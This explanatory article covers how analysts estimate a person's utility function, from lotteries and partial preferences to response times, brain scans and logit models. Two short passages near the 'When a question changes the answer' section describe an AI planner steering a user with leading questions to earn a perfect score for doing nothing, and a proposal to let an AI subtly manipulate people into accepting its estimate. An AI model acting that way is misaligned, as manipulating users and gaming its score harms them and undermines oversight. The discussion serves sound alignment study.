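# Estimating a person's utility function in practice: data, methods and errors

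## What is being estimated?

A utility function assigns a number to every possible outcome, with higher numbers for outcomes the person prefers. Economists use utility functions to explain what people buy and which risks they accept. Decision analysts work them out with patients or managers who face a hard choice, and machine-learning researchers fit them to human choices so that software can act on what people want. An analyst can't observe a person's utility function directly and has to estimate it from what the person says and does.

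The word "utility" once meant a quantity of pleasure, and economists took preferences to follow from it. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Preferences* (2006), the economist Vilfredo Pareto objected that nobody could measure pleasure accurately and urged social scientists to rely only on comparisons. Since then, most theories have started from preferences and used utility numbers only to summarise them. A high utility means that the person ranks an outcome highly, however much pleasure it would bring.

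Most estimates cover a narrow range of outcomes, such as the possible results of an operation. In 2019 Stuart Armstrong, a researcher at the Future of Humanity Institute in Oxford, proposed combining a person's many small, partial and often conflicting preferences into a utility function for everything that person cares about. He wanted a goal that a powerful AI system could pursue on the person's behalf without disaster, and he thought even a rough version would be useful.

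### Rankings and scales

Suppose Anna would most like to spend the evening at a concert, then at a film, then at home. The numbers 3, 2 and 1 represent this ranking, and so do 100, 2 and 1, because an ordinal scale records only the order of the options, not the size of the gaps between them. To be ranked this way, her preferences must be complete and transitive. Complete means that for any two outcomes, she prefers one or finds them equally good. Transitive means that if she prefers the concert to the film and the film to staying at home, she also prefers the concert to staying at home.

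An analyst needs to know more than the order of Anna's preferences to give the gaps between utilities a meaning. The extra information usually comes from choices that involve risk, an approach that Frank Ramsey pioneered in the 1920s and John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern refined in 1944. Let an evening at home have utility 0 and the concert utility 1. Anna can have the film for certain, or a lottery that gives her the concert with probability p and an evening at home otherwise. If she finds the two equally good when p is 0.6, the film's utility equals the lottery's expected utility, which is the average of its outcomes' utilities weighted by their probabilities: 0.6 × 1 + 0.4 × 0 = 0.6.

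| | Home | Film | Concert |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anna's utilities | 0 | 0.6 | 1 |
| The same, times 50, plus 10 | 10 | 40 | 60 |
| The first row squared | 0 | 0.36 | 1 |

The first two rows contain the same information. In both, the step from home to the film is one and a half times the step from the film to the concert, and every lottery is ranked the same way. The third row keeps Anna's ranking of the outcomes but wrongly predicts some of her choices. It puts the film (0.36) below a fifty-fifty lottery between the concert and home (0.5), but Anna prefers the film.

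An analyst may therefore multiply all of a person's utilities by any positive number and add any constant. The zero point and the unit are arbitrary, as they are for temperature. Celsius and Fahrenheit have different zero points and units, but the larger of two temperature differences is the same on both scales. Ratios of the utilities themselves mean nothing, since the concert has 1.67 times the film's utility in the first row and 1.5 times in the second.

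The arbitrary unit also makes it hard to compare people's utilities. Even if Ben's utilities also run from 0 to 1, an analyst cannot tell from the two functions how many of Ben's units equal one of Anna's. Armstrong treats merging different people's functions as a separate, later problem. In *Combining individual preference utility functions* he describes the obvious method, weighting each person's function by some measure of intensity and adding them up. He notes that this is difficult because many people have preferences about how others behave or what others experience, including what religion they follow. Estimating one person's utility function does not require solving these problems.

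### Partial preferences and short questions

Nobody has a table like Anna's for every outcome in the world. On Armstrong's account, people instead have partial preferences. They compare a few situations in a mental model that differ in one respect, all else equal. His examples in *Simple and composite partial preferences* (2019) include finding one painting better than another and not liking to get punched. In the Future of Life Institute interview *Synthesizing a human's preferences into a utility function with Stuart Armstrong* (2019), he describes someone who is going to the cinema and would prefer to bring a person they like. The mental model includes the film, the person going and whether the companion is there. The rest of the universe could be quite different without changing the judgement.

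Armstrong formalizes the idea in *One-step hypothetical preferences*. A mental model contains properties, each with a range of possible values. The person compares two sets of values, and the judgement is a number J. If J(companion, no companion) is positive, the person prefers to have company, and swapping the two situations flips the sign. The size of J is the weight of the partial preference, meaning its strength relative to the person's other partial preferences. Armstrong admits that weight is hard to define, but some such quantity is necessary because a mild wish for a better seat should not count as much as a horror of being embarrassed on stage.

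Decision theorists use "partial preference" slightly differently, for a preference about one aspect of an option, such as the cost or fire safety of a building design. Armstrong uses the term for a comparison a person makes in their head. He takes this comparison to be the preference itself, even if the person lies about what they want or acts against it.

A person has very few of these comparisons in mind at any moment. Someone busy explaining an idea is not thinking about music or politics, but would think of either at once if asked. Armstrong therefore relies on one-step hypotheticals, which are short questions about an imagined situation, chosen to disturb the person's existing views as little as possible. An everyday example is "Would you rather walk home or take the bus if it rained?" The question may also be new to the person, and Armstrong suggests asking whether Neanderthals should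 have human rights if a tribe of them turned up today. It should be the first such question in, say, a week, because every further exchange gives the questioner another chance to create a preference where none existed. The judgement that the question prompts is what counts, so the person need not reply.

A single question can prompt several judgements. Armstrong imagines that during the fire at Notre-Dame ten firefighters could have saved a relic said to be part of the True Cross, at a 10% risk that all ten would die. One person immediately responds that no object is worth a life, which is a simple partial preference. Another considers the relic's history, the millions who might enjoy it, the feelings of believers, the youth of the firefighters and the risks they accepted with the job, and weighs these against one expected death. Armstrong counts the long answer as a collection of partial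 preferences linked by reasoning. An analyst who recorded only the final "no" would lose most of these preferences.

### From partial preferences to one function

Armstrong uses "synthesis" to mean the whole procedure that turns weighted partial preferences into one utility function. The first step is finding the partial preferences, and in the interview he calls this the most important part, since it determines what will be combined.

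The next step is to group similar partial preferences and extend them to situations the person has never considered. A reluctance to walk down a dark alley might belong with other fears of violence and theft, and the group can then be applied to places without alleys. Armstrong leaves the grouping to machine learning, but the extension is harder. He considers human values contradictory, changeable, manipulable and underdefined, and regards only their being underdefined as a serious obstacle. His example is a dubious politician who wins an election and starts to govern in an authoritarian way. People think they should resist tyranny and put up with ordinary democratic defeat. This case has features of both, so they may have no partial preference about it until something pushes them towards one category. Armstrong later worked on this step under the name "concept extrapolation". AXRP's *Concept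 Extrapolation with Stuart Armstrong* (2022), a podcast interview, describes the worry that an AI's picture of the world will improve while its goals keep their old, naive definitions.

Once the partial preferences cover the same outcomes, the synthesis weights them and adds them together. Armstrong expects most conflicts to end in compromise, because two human preferences are rarely exact opposites. But the addition needs some care. *Toy model piece 5 combining partial preferences* (2019) gives a case in which plain addition ties two outcomes even though the only direct comparison between them favours one.

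The last step adds meta-preferences, which are preferences about which preferences to have or how to combine them, such as "I want to be more generous." By default, Armstrong's procedure gives the wish to be thin no special priority over the wish to eat the cake on the table. But many people want their long-term wishes to take priority, and the procedure then gives the long-term wish more weight. Meta-preferences also have weights, so a vague desire to be consistent need not override a strong love for a particular person.

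Armstrong's *Full toy model for preference learning* (2019) applies the sequence to an imaginary robot that sorts red cubes and blue eggs into bins. The robot has partial preferences about where each object should lie. Their weights vary a little with the phrasing of the question, so Armstrong gives each weight a mean and a standard deviation. He then adds two meta-preferences. The first is that only the preferences involving bins should matter, and it is strong enough to remove the robot's dislike of leaving things on the conveyor belt. The second is that cubes and eggs should be treated the same. It brings the two sets of preferences closer together but is too weak to make them equal.

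When a purple cube arrives, the robot could ignore it, treat it as a red cube that counts for less, or start another bin for in-between objects. All three policies fit the robot's earlier preferences. Armstrong says the choice depends on how the machine learning happens to extrapolate, on the designer's defaults or on the robot's meta-preferences. He accepts that people's existing preferences also leave such choices open, and he aims for an adequate synthesis without claiming that there is a single correct one.

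The result describes the person as they are at about the time of asking. Armstrong does not try to improve their character, so a selfish person gets a selfish function. He does filter out factual mistakes. If someone wants to date a particular person only because they expect it to make them happy and respected, the synthesis keeps the wishes for happiness and respect, and drops the wish for the date if the date would bring neither.

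### The case for a utility function, and a doubt

Armstrong knows that people do not have utility functions, but he constructs one anyway, partly for stability. In the interview he describes a diner who accepts an offer to trade chocolate mousse for cherry pie, and then another to trade the cherry pie for maple pie. If a person's preferences are inconsistent, what they end up with depends on the order of the offers, and their preferences can keep drifting in directions nobody chose. Philosophers use a stronger example, called the money pump. A stamp collector prefers stamp A to B, B to C and C to A, and will pay ten cents for each improvement. Starting with A, she trades it for C, C for B and B for A, which leaves her with her original stamp and thirty cents poorer.

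The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that this argument works only if the collector would always pay some sum for the next trade, whatever trades have gone before. Armstrong grants that real people notice that they are trading in a circle and stop. They avoid the endless loss, but they keep whichever dessert they happened to have when they stopped.

His other reason is that a utility function is easier to transfer between agents or situations than a set of habits or rules, because it specifies the goal but not the means. It can also be as complicated as anyone likes. For example, if a person wants their tastes to depend on the order in which they encounter things, the function can include that history.

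That flexibility makes estimation harder. Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, consider a shopper who buys ten apples and then two oranges. A function that values apples above oranges explains the purchases, but a useless function that gives a utility of one to exactly that sequence explains them equally well. Without some limits on the shape of the function, we cannot tell the two apart from the data.

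Zhi-Xuan and colleagues also doubt that a utility function is the right thing to estimate. Using one assumes that a person can always trade one value off against another, and they think this is sometimes false. For example, someone might have to choose between staying in a democracy at severe risk of poverty and emigrating to a country that offers material security but no political freedom. This person may prefer neither option and yet not find them equally good. Giving both the same utility would be wrong, because a small rise in income in either country should then decide the choice, and for many people it would not. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues cite empirical studies in which people had incomplete preferences of this sort, and they conclude that utility functions can at best approximate what people prefer.

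How much harm this does depends on why the preference is missing. If the person has not thought about the choice but would reach a single answer on reflection, more questions will help. Sometimes several answers would be equally faithful to the person, and the synthesis has to pick one, which Armstrong accepts. The problem is with choices that no amount of reflection would resolve, such as one between the death of a friend and the deaths of two acquaintances, because the synthesis would make up a comparison that the person does not make.

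One remedy, among several alternatives that Zhi-Xuan and colleagues list, is to give each outcome an interval instead of a single number and to call one outcome better than another only when its whole interval lies above the other's. They concede that utility functions are useful largely because they are compact, since a list of someone's comparisons would take up an enormous amount of space and give little guidance in a new situation. Their objection applies most strongly to Armstrong's aim of covering everything a person cares about, and much less to narrow decisions in which people are already willing to weigh one thing against another.

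### The ideal and the estimate

Armstrong writes U_H for the ideal utility function, which the synthesis would yield for a person H given complete data and unlimited computation. To compute it exactly, an AI would need a perfect model of H's brain, knowledge of the universe, unlimited computing power and H's answers to millions of questions that nobody has asked. Asking H all of them would not work, because the definition requires H's reaction to each question as if it were the first, and answering one question changes H slightly. *Some Comments on Stuart Armstrong's "Research Agenda v0.9"* (2019), a reply to the proposal, suggests that much of the difficulty may lie in this first stage, where the AI must recover the mental model along with the preference.

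Rohin Shah's *What is ambitious value learning?* (2018) separates the problem of defining what an AI system should do from the problem of computing it. Shah allows the definition to use hopelessly impractical means, including unlimited queries and simulated worlds in which people have false memories. Even a definition that nobody can carry out may be useful as a target, because one can ask how far a practical method falls short of it.

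The estimated utility function, V_H, is the approximation to U_H that someone can compute in practice from the available data. Armstrong expects V_H to differ considerably from U_H but argues that acting on it could still turn out well, a claim that needs separate examination.

Armstrong illustrates the difference between them with a small violin in *A small example of one-step hypotheticals* (2019). He supposes that H prices the violin in answer to many hypothetical questions, asked at different times and in different words. The prices vary widely around a mean of about 5.5. They differ between morning, midday and evening, and they shift when the description includes the word "handmade", which is accurate. Constructing U_H would mean taking all of this into account and using H's meta-preferences to decide whether H judges better in the evening and whether the fondness for handmade things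 is genuine. A real questioner can ask only one or two questions before H's attitude to the violin changes. With so few answers, the best course is to draw on H's valuations of other objects. If those also vary with the time of day, the questioner can correct a single price for the violin accordingly.

A reader of the post asked whether the later answers are the tainted ones, since people usually expect an opinion to improve with thought. Armstrong's preference for first reactions is a decision about what U_H should mean. An analyst who trusted considered answers more would be estimating a different function.

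Some of the scatter in H's answers about the violin may be response error, which is variation in a person's answers that does not reflect any difference in what they prefer. To separate this error from differences in preference, the analyst needs a choice model, an assumed rule that links a person's utilities to their answers or choices. A strict rule assumes that H always picks the option with the higher utility, while a looser one allows occasional mistakes, most often when the options are close in utility. If the assumed rule differs from how H answers, the model is misspecified, and the analyst may mistake a habit of speech for a preference.

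Regret measures the harm from a wrong estimate as the utility lost by acting on it instead of on the true function. Suppose Anna's true utilities are 0.6 for the film and 1 for the concert. If V_H is higher for the film, she goes to the film and her regret is 0.4. If both values of V_H are wrong but the concert's is still higher, she goes to the concert and her regret is zero.

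## What evidence can be collected, and what must be assumed to read it?

Nobody can record a preference directly, so an analyst needs an assumption to turn data such as an answer, a purchase or a brain signal into evidence of what a person prefers. The table shows what seven sources of data might yield about Anna's choice of evening.

| Source | What the analyst records | What the analyst must assume |
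|---|---|---|
| Stated choice | Anna says she would go to the concert | She reports her view honestly and would stand by it if the tickets were real |
| Rating | Concert 9, film 7, home 3 | Equal steps on the scale are equal steps in utility |
| Choice between lotteries | She takes the film over a fifty-fifty chance of the concert or home | She weighs each outcome by its probability |
| Written explanation | "The concert, because my friends are going" | The reasons she gives are the ones that moved her |
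| Response time | She picks the concert within a second | She decides faster when the gap in utility is wider |
| Brain measurement | A stronger signal for the concert | The signal rises with utility |
| Observed behaviour | She buys a film ticket | She knew her options and chose the one she wanted |

### Stated choices, ratings and lotteries

Asking people what they would choose is easy, and the questions can cover situations they will never face, such as the arrival of a Neanderthal tribe. But hypothetical answers have no consequences for the person giving them. *Neural Activity Reveals Preferences Without Choices* (Smith, Bernheim and colleagues, 2013) reports that people answering hypothetical questions typically overstate how much they would pay and lean towards options that seem virtuous. To reduce these biases, researchers have tried asking people to swear an oath or say how certain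 they are, and have corrected the answers afterwards using the statistical relationship between hypothetical and real choices. Economists still use hypothetical questions mainly for things that nobody buys, such as a pristine coastline.

Whether an overstatement is an error depends on what the analyst wants to estimate. Suppose a man says he would give $50 to a charity, then gives $10. An economist predicting donations will treat the $50 as wrong. Armstrong would not necessarily do so, because he takes the preference to be the comparison in the man's head, and the man may sincerely think that giving $50 is better. For Armstrong, the stated $50 is misleading only if the man said it to look generous. He therefore accepts stated preferences as good evidence where people are likely to be honest about their mental models.

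A rating gives a degree of liking in a single answer, but the size of the steps between ratings is uncertain. Anna's ratings make the step from home to the film twice as large as the step from the film to the concert, while her choices between lotteries made it one and a half times as large. *Assessing the validity and reliability of computational phenotyping of motivation* tests how much choices add to ratings. Participants rated items, chose between pairs and made yes-or-no choices. Values inferred from all three tasks predicted choices that the researchers had held back better than the ratings alone did, although the evidence was weak for choices between two efforts.

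Choices between lotteries measure utility correctly only if the person weighs outcomes by their stated probabilities. We gave the film a utility of 0.6 because Anna found it as good as a 0.6 chance of the concert. If she treats a 0.6 chance as though it were 0.5, the film's utility is 0.5, but we can't tell that from her answer alone.

### Written explanations

A person's explanation of one answer can reveal several preferences behind it. Armstrong calls a partial preference simple when it comes from a single comparison in one mental model. In the Notre-Dame example, the instant reply that no object is worth a life is simple, and so is the opposite reply that the relic is well worth ten lives because millions have worshipped it.

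The long answer, which was Armstrong's own, includes both ordinary preferences about the relic and the firefighters and meta-preferences about how to reason. He warned himself against favouring the status quo, and he decided to treat a 10% risk of ten deaths much like one certain death. He ended up opposing the rescue but would have changed his mind if the risk had been lower or more people had valued the relic.

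If an analyst records this answer as "lives matter more than relics", the estimate will be wrong when the risk to life is one in a million. The person's explanation lets the analyst record the separate preferences and recombine them for the new case.

Explanations can be unreliable because people may not know why they chose as they did. Smith and colleagues point to evidence that automatic processes outside people's awareness influence their choices, and people can't report those processes. An analyst could test a stated reason, such as the firefighters' age, by changing that detail and checking whether the answer changes, but each further question may also change the person.

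### Response times

A choice shows which option a person prefers, but not how strongly. *ResponseRank* (Kaufmann, Keim and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of someone who chooses apples over oranges and bananas over grapes, which doesn't reveal which preference is stronger. The time a person takes to choose may help indicate the strength, because people tend to hesitate when they value two options almost equally.

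The best-known account of this is the drift-diffusion model. It assumes that evidence for the two options builds up unevenly in the person's mind until it reaches a threshold for one of them. The average speed of the build-up, called the drift v, depends on the difference in utility. The threshold b reflects how much evidence the person needs before deciding. The chance of choosing the better option is 1/(1 + e^(−2bv)), and the average time is (b/v) × tanh(bv), where tanh is a function that levels off at 1. With b set to 1, the formulas give these values:

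| Drift v | Chance of choosing the better option | Average time |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 88% | 0.76 |
| 3 | 99.8% | 0.33 |
| 6 | over 99.99% | 0.17 |

The person almost always picks the better option in both of the last two rows, so choices alone barely distinguish them, but the average response time halves between them. If the model is right, we can use response times to measure the strength of preferences that are too strong to measure from choices.

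Echenique, Fallah and Jordan (2025), in *A General Framework for Estimating Preferences Using Response Time Data*, applied the model to an experiment in which 100 people each made about 141 choices between a sum of money now and ten dollars later. They fitted a separate model to each person's first 100 choices and used it to predict the rest. The model got 6.3% of the predictions wrong when it used response times and 7.5% wrong when it used choices alone. For almost 90% of the people, including response times also lowered the estimated rate at which money lost value with delay.

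This is modest evidence that response times measure strength of preference. The experiment tested predictions of choices and did not independently measure how strongly participants felt. The result also depends on the assumed decision process, because a rival model, in which the two options race to a threshold, got 12.2% of the predictions wrong.

A slow answer can have other causes. A cautious person has a higher threshold and takes longer even when the difference in utility is the same. Kaufmann and colleagues note that personal speed and task complexity both affect response times, so they compare times only within groups of similar answers, such as those from one person. They tested this use of response times on simulated data, which cannot show how well it works with real people.

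Response times can also help show which option a person prefers when choices are noisy. Suppose a man picks tea over coffee 60% of the time. He may slightly favour tea on most days and strongly favour coffee on the others, in which case coffee could have the higher average utility. But a strong preference for coffee should make him choose it quickly, so if he is slow whenever he picks coffee, the analyst can rule this explanation out. *Time will tell* (2018) develops this argument into a general test that needs no assumption about how the noise is distributed. The test requires the full distribution of response times, not just an average or median.

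### Brain measurements

*Neural Random Utility* (Webb, Levy and colleagues, 2019) reanalysed an experiment in which 12 people looked at 20 consumer goods in an fMRI scanner, which tracks brain activity through changes in blood oxygen. The researchers measured each person's response to each good 11 times over about an hour, in brain regions that earlier work had linked to value. Each person then chose between every pair of goods, twice. People chose the good with the stronger response 56% of the time, compared with the 50% expected from guessing. For the pairs ranked furthest apart by response, they did so 83% of the time.

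The difference between the two figures suggests that the signal contains some information about the strength of preferences. Webb and colleagues also found that people were less likely to switch their choice on the second round when the two signals were further apart. However, they attributed over 95% of the variance in their model to measurement error, though their method probably overstates this figure. Even after a partial correction, the scans predicted choices barely as well as the goods' prices and quality ratings did, but adding the scans to the prices and ratings improved the predictions. Brain activity therefore tracks the strength of preferences when averaged over many choices, but it is a poor guide to any single choice.

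Smith and colleagues scanned the brains of 27 people as they looked at 100 snacks, without knowing that they would later choose between them. For each person, a model fitted to 48 pairs of snacks used the scans to predict the choices in two other pairs. For just over half of the people, the model was right 68.2% of the time. In this group, when the predicted probability of a choice was ten percentage points higher, people made that choice about eight points more often. For the others, the model did not do significantly better than chance. The scans were meant to replace data on choices, but an analyst still needs a person's choices to find out which group that person belongs to.

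Electroencephalography (EEG), which uses electrodes on the scalp, is another option. In *EEG-Based Brain-LLM Interface for Human Preference Aligned Generation*, Zhang, Shen and colleagues (2026) recorded ten people as they each judged 130 AI-generated images. Their best model distinguished "satisfied" from "unsatisfied" with 81% accuracy, but it didn't measure how strong a preference was. The researchers also left out images that a participant had rated inconsistently, which probably included many of the weakest preferences. Some images contained mistakes, such as the wrong number of objects, so part of the signal may reflect noticing an error rather than disliking the picture.

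### Why behaviour is not enough

Observed behaviour has real consequences for the person, and data on it accumulate without anyone asking questions. But Smith and colleagues point out that analysts often need strong assumptions about what a person expected to tell which options the person was choosing between. If Anna bought a film ticket rather than a concert ticket, the concert may have sold out, or she may never have heard of it.

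Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, show that the problem remains even if an observer knows what a person would do in every situation. The observer wants to split this behaviour into a reward function and a planner. The reward function represents the person's goals and plays the role of a utility function. The planner turns those goals into actions and includes all the person's biases.

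Two agents choose between drinks. The rational agent has utilities of 1 for tea, 0.6 for coffee and 0 for water, and picks the option with the highest expected utility. The anti-rational agent has the opposite utilities and always picks the option with the lowest expected utility.

| Offer | Rational agent | Anti-rational agent | What both pick |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tea or coffee | 1 or 0.6 | −1 or −0.6 | Tea |
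| Coffee or water | 0.6 or 0 | −0.6 or 0 | Coffee |
| Coffee, or a fifty-fifty chance of tea or water | 0.6 or 0.5 | −0.6 or −0.5 | Coffee |

Suppose a rational agent prefers tea to water, while an anti-rational agent has the opposite preferences but always picks the option it likes least. Both will choose tea, and they will make the same choice from any other set of drinks. But a waiter who wants to please them should bring tea to the rational agent and water to the anti-rational one. A third agent could make the same choices out of habit, without caring about any of the drinks. Response times don't show which kind of agent is choosing, because the anti-rational agent might also decide fastest when the difference in utility between the options is largest.

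Occam's razor, the preference for simple explanations, cannot rule out the anti-rational agent, even though that agent seems contrived. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that describes both the goals and the planner. Reversing both takes only two minus signs, so a program that describes a person with the opposite goals and planner is almost the same length as one that describes their actual goals and planner.

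Some of the simplest explanations of a person's behaviour are useless. Any explanation must contain enough information to reproduce the behaviour, and these add almost nothing to that. One supposes that the person's only goal is to do exactly what they do, and another that they have no goals and simply act that way. A realistic explanation is longer because it must also describe the person's biases precisely. One experiment found that the last digits of people's social security numbers affected how much they would pay for goods, and the effect seemed stronger for chocolate than for wine. A full account of one person would need this level of detail for every bias.

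These ambiguities could be harmful. Without further assumptions, whatever an AI system does on the person's behalf, some reward function that fits the person's behaviour would give the system at least half the maximum possible regret.

The argument about opposite goals is the stronger part of the result, but it assumes a reasonable programming language, because someone could design a language in which the true explanation is the shortest program. Armstrong and Mindermann also conjecture that realistic explanations are never among the simplest, and they support this with informal arguments. One reader objected that goals make behaviour easier to describe. For example, when two hockey teams change ends, an observer who knows that each team wants to score can predict the new pattern of play. Armstrong replied that the simplest way to divide up an agent may still not separate its preferences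 from everything else, and that this is worth testing.

Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that the observer needs normative assumptions, which are beliefs about what people are likely to want or what counts as roughly rational. Observation alone cannot supply them. People use such assumptions whenever they judge each other's motives, and their judgements often agree. Practical methods also rely on them. For example, Echenique and colleagues assume in their model that evidence tends to build up in favour of the option with the higher utility, which excludes the anti-rational agent from the start.

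Asking people which of their own choices were mistakes does not remove the need for assumptions. Armstrong and Mindermann cite research on the Allais paradox, in which many people make a pair of lottery choices that cannot both maximize expected utility, whatever their utility function. Participants in that research disagreed about which choices were rational, and some changed their minds after hearing an argument.

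### Looking inside the person

Armstrong distinguishes between agents that behave identically by defining preferences as comparisons in people's mental models. The rational agent takes tea because it judges tea to be better than coffee, while the anti-rational agent takes tea despite judging it to be worse. Armstrong acknowledges that this definition is also a normative assumption, because he chose to call these comparisons preferences and no fact forced him to.

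Knowledge about an agent can be divided into three kinds. Black-box knowledge covers what the agent does in every situation. White-box knowledge adds the internal process that produces the behaviour, but leaves its parts unlabelled. Structured white-box knowledge adds labels showing which parts hold beliefs, which hold preferences and which select actions. For a robot, white-box knowledge would be like having its source code with randomly named variables, and structured white-box knowledge would be like having the same code with meaningful names. People have some black-box knowledge of each other from watching behaviour, and some structured white-box knowledge, as when they see a speaker freeze on stage and recognise fear.

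Many internal processes could produce the same behaviour. Simplicity is a good guide to choosing between them, but it helps little in deciding which parts of a process to call beliefs and which to call preferences. For example, if observations feed into two modules, which both feed into a third that selects actions, an analyst could label either of the first two "beliefs" and the other "preferences" without changing the structure of the diagram. Armstrong wants to narrow the choice of labels using what people already know about minds, such as that preferences usually change more slowly than beliefs, or that a red face and shouting are signs of anger. He does not know how much of this knowledge an AI system would need. A few rules might be enough, or beliefs, preferences and biases might be too entangled to separate even with a large set of examples.

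Brain scans also have the labelling problem. In the experiment that Webb and colleagues reanalysed, the researchers had located the relevant brain regions by scanning people as they decided whether to play lotteries. They could call the activity there "value" only by assuming that people choose what they value, so an anti-rational person's scans could have received the same label.

One of Armstrong's readers asked whether any internal part of a person has to correspond to preferences. Preferences might instead be something that only an outside observer calculates from many internal quantities, as economists calculate inflation from millions of prices. Armstrong agrees that preferences are a way of interpreting people, but thinks a careful definition might still pick out something natural. Another reader argued that once an analyst has settled on a model of the person and a procedure, there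 are no further "actual preferences" to check the result against. If that is right, better brain data could bring V_H closer to U_H but could never show that U_H was the right target.

### When a question changes the answer

No scanner can yet read mental models, so an analyst has to ask people about them. But asking about a preference can create one that wasn't there before. Someone who has never wondered whether plants might be conscious may form an opinion while answering, and a long conversation can push that opinion to an extreme. Armstrong and Mindermann cite evidence that changing the order of the questions can change how people assess their own values.

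The danger is greater when the questioner benefits from the answer. Suppose an AI system plans Anna's evenings and receives a score based on V_H, which it also estimates from her answers. Arranging a concert takes effort, unlike an evening at home. The system might use leading questions about crowds, noise and late trains to get Anna to say she likes staying at home best. It would then earn a perfect score for doing nothing. Anna's regret, measured by her original utilities, would be 1, the whole difference between the concert and home.

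One-step hypotheticals leave little room for persuasion, because the description must be short. Armstrong also gives less weight to answers about extreme situations, because familiar concepts may no longer apply. A conscious plant, for instance, may not be a plant in the usual sense. He counts a conditional preference, such as a wish to believe any theory that one finds convincing, only if a small amount of information would satisfy its condition. Otherwise, a questioner could use that wish to justify hours of argument.

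His other protection is to remove the system's incentive to steer the answers. U_H describes the person at about the time the questioning begins, so a system that aims to satisfy U_H gains nothing by changing Anna's mind later. It would gain from doing so if its goal were to satisfy whatever she ends up saying. The protection is incomplete because the system still has to decide how her answers relate to U_H, and some ways of interpreting human irrationality would bring the incentive back.

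People may reject an estimate simply because a machine tells them that it is what they really want. Armstrong suggests involving them in building the estimate, and he considers letting the AI system subtly manipulate them into accepting it if it seems safe. A reader warned that people who discovered this would rebel even more and trust the system less. Manipulating Anna into agreeing would also make her agreement weak evidence that the estimate is correct.

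Strict limits on how often a person is questioned make data slow to collect. In the data used by Echenique and colleagues, each person made roughly 141 choices. At one question a week, that would take more than two and a half years, and the person's preferences could change in that time. An analyst who asks all the questions in one sitting has to assume that the early questions did not alter the later answers.

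## How are answers turned into numbers?

### The standard gamble

Von Neumann and Morgenstern's lottery method, which gave Anna's film a utility of 0.6, is called the standard gamble. The worst outcome has a utility of 0 and the best a utility of 1. To measure the utility of a middle outcome, the analyst offers the person a choice between having it for certain and a gamble with a chance p of the best outcome and otherwise the worst. The analyst adjusts p by trial and error until the person finds the two options equally good, and that value of p is the middle outcome's utility.

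Suppose Anna can win anything from nothing to $1,000. The analyst offers her a choice between $400 for certain and a gamble that pays $1,000 or nothing. She takes the $400 when the gamble has a 50% chance of paying out, but chooses the gamble when the chance is 70%, so the utility of $400 is between 0.5 and 0.7. At 60% she finds the two options equally good, so the utility of $400 is 0.6. The same procedure gives $100 a utility of 0.25.

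| Amount | Utility | Utility added per extra $100 |
|---|---|---|
| $0 | 0 | |
| $100 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| $400 | 0.60 | 0.12 |
| $1,000 | 1 | 0.07 |

Extra money is worth less to Anna the more she already has, so her utility curve is concave, meaning it rises more and more slowly as her money increases. A concave curve is associated with risk aversion. Anna finds a 60% chance of $1,000 no better than a sure $400, even though the gamble pays $600 on average.

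The analyst can also use the numbers to predict choices Anna was never asked about. A coin toss between $100 and $1,000 has an expected utility of 0.5 × 0.25 + 0.5 × 1 = 0.625. A sure $400 has a utility of 0.6, which is slightly less, so Anna should prefer the coin toss.

The method relies on two assumptions besides complete and transitive preferences. Continuity means that some value of p always makes the two options equally good. It fails if the worst outcome is so terrible that Anna would accept no risk of it. Independence means that if she prefers A to B, she also prefers a 30% chance of A to a 30% chance of B when the other 70% is the same in both gambles. Many people violate independence in the Allais paradox, and people also systematically misjudge stated probabilities.

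If the function covers everything Anna cares about, the ends of its scale are extreme situations, which is a problem because Armstrong gives less weight to answers about those. But the analyst can start with familiar outcomes and extend the scale later. For example, the analyst can ask Anna what chance of winning $1,000, if she would otherwise lose $500, would be as good as no change. If she answers 60%, then 0 = 0.6 × 1 + 0.4 × u, so the loss has a utility of −1.5, and the earlier numbers stay the same.

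### When answers vary

Searching for p in this way works badly if the person's answers vary. If Anna's balance point is 0.6 but she carelessly takes the gamble when p is 0.5, the analyst will search only below 0.5 and miss it. Such slips are common. Chen and Liu (2026), in *Eliciting Von Neumann–Morgenstern utility from discrete choices with response error*, cite evidence that people's choices between risky options are consistent only about 75–85% of the time.

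A random utility model allows for this. It assumes that each option has a fixed utility V, that a fresh random error is added each time the person considers it, and that the person picks the option with the higher total. If the errors follow a Gumbel distribution, which resembles a bell curve with a longer tail on one side, the chance of choosing A over B is:

P(A over B) = e^(V_A) / (e^(V_A) + e^(V_B)) = 1 / (1 + e^(−(V_A − V_B)))

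This is the Bradley-Terry model, also known as the binary logit model. The choice probability depends only on the gap between the two utilities. The drift-diffusion model of response times gives the same formula, with 2bv in place of the gap.

Suppose Anna chooses the concert over the film 75% of the time. The odds are 75 to 25, or 3. Under the formula, the odds equal e raised to the power of the gap, so the gap is the natural logarithm of 3, about 1.10.

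| Share of choices for A | Odds | Utility gap, in noise units |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1 | 0 |
| 60% | 1.5 | 0.41 |
| 75% | 3 | 1.10 |
| 90% | 9 | 2.20 |
| 99% | 99 | 4.60 |

One noise unit is the scale of the random error, usually written σ. On the scale from 0 to 1, Anna's utilities were 1 for the concert, 0.6 for the film and 0 for home. If the gap of 0.4 between the concert and the film equals 1.10 noise units, σ is about 0.36. The model then predicts she will choose the film over staying at home 84% of the time and the concert over staying at home 94%. Someone with the same utilities but a σ of 0.1 would choose the concert over the film 98% of the time.

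The formula thus gives the size of a gap a meaning without using lotteries. But it measures how reliably a person chooses one option over another, which can differ from how much risk they would take to get the option they prefer. Almost anyone offered $11 or $10 takes the $11. If Anna does so 99% of the time, the formula puts the gap at 4.6 noise units, four times the gap between the concert and the film. A standard gamble would show that she hardly cares about the extra dollar. The formula overstates the gap because it assumes equally large errors for every pair, whereas two sums of money are very easy to compare.

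An analyst who wants to predict risky choices should therefore include gambles among the questions. Developers of language models often fit the logit formula to people's comparisons of a model's outputs. *Preferences and How to Learn Them*, a set of notes connecting economics with machine learning, similarly proposes also asking whether people would rather have reliably mediocre outputs or outputs that are great 90% of the time and bad 10% of the time.

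The logit formula can also mispredict choices among more than two options. Suppose a commuter chooses equally often between a car and a blue bus, and the bus company adds a red bus that is otherwise identical. The formula keeps the odds between the car and the blue bus at one to one, so it predicts that the commuter will use each of the three for a third of trips. But the commuter would probably still drive half the time and split the other half between the buses. Questions with only two options avoid this mistake.

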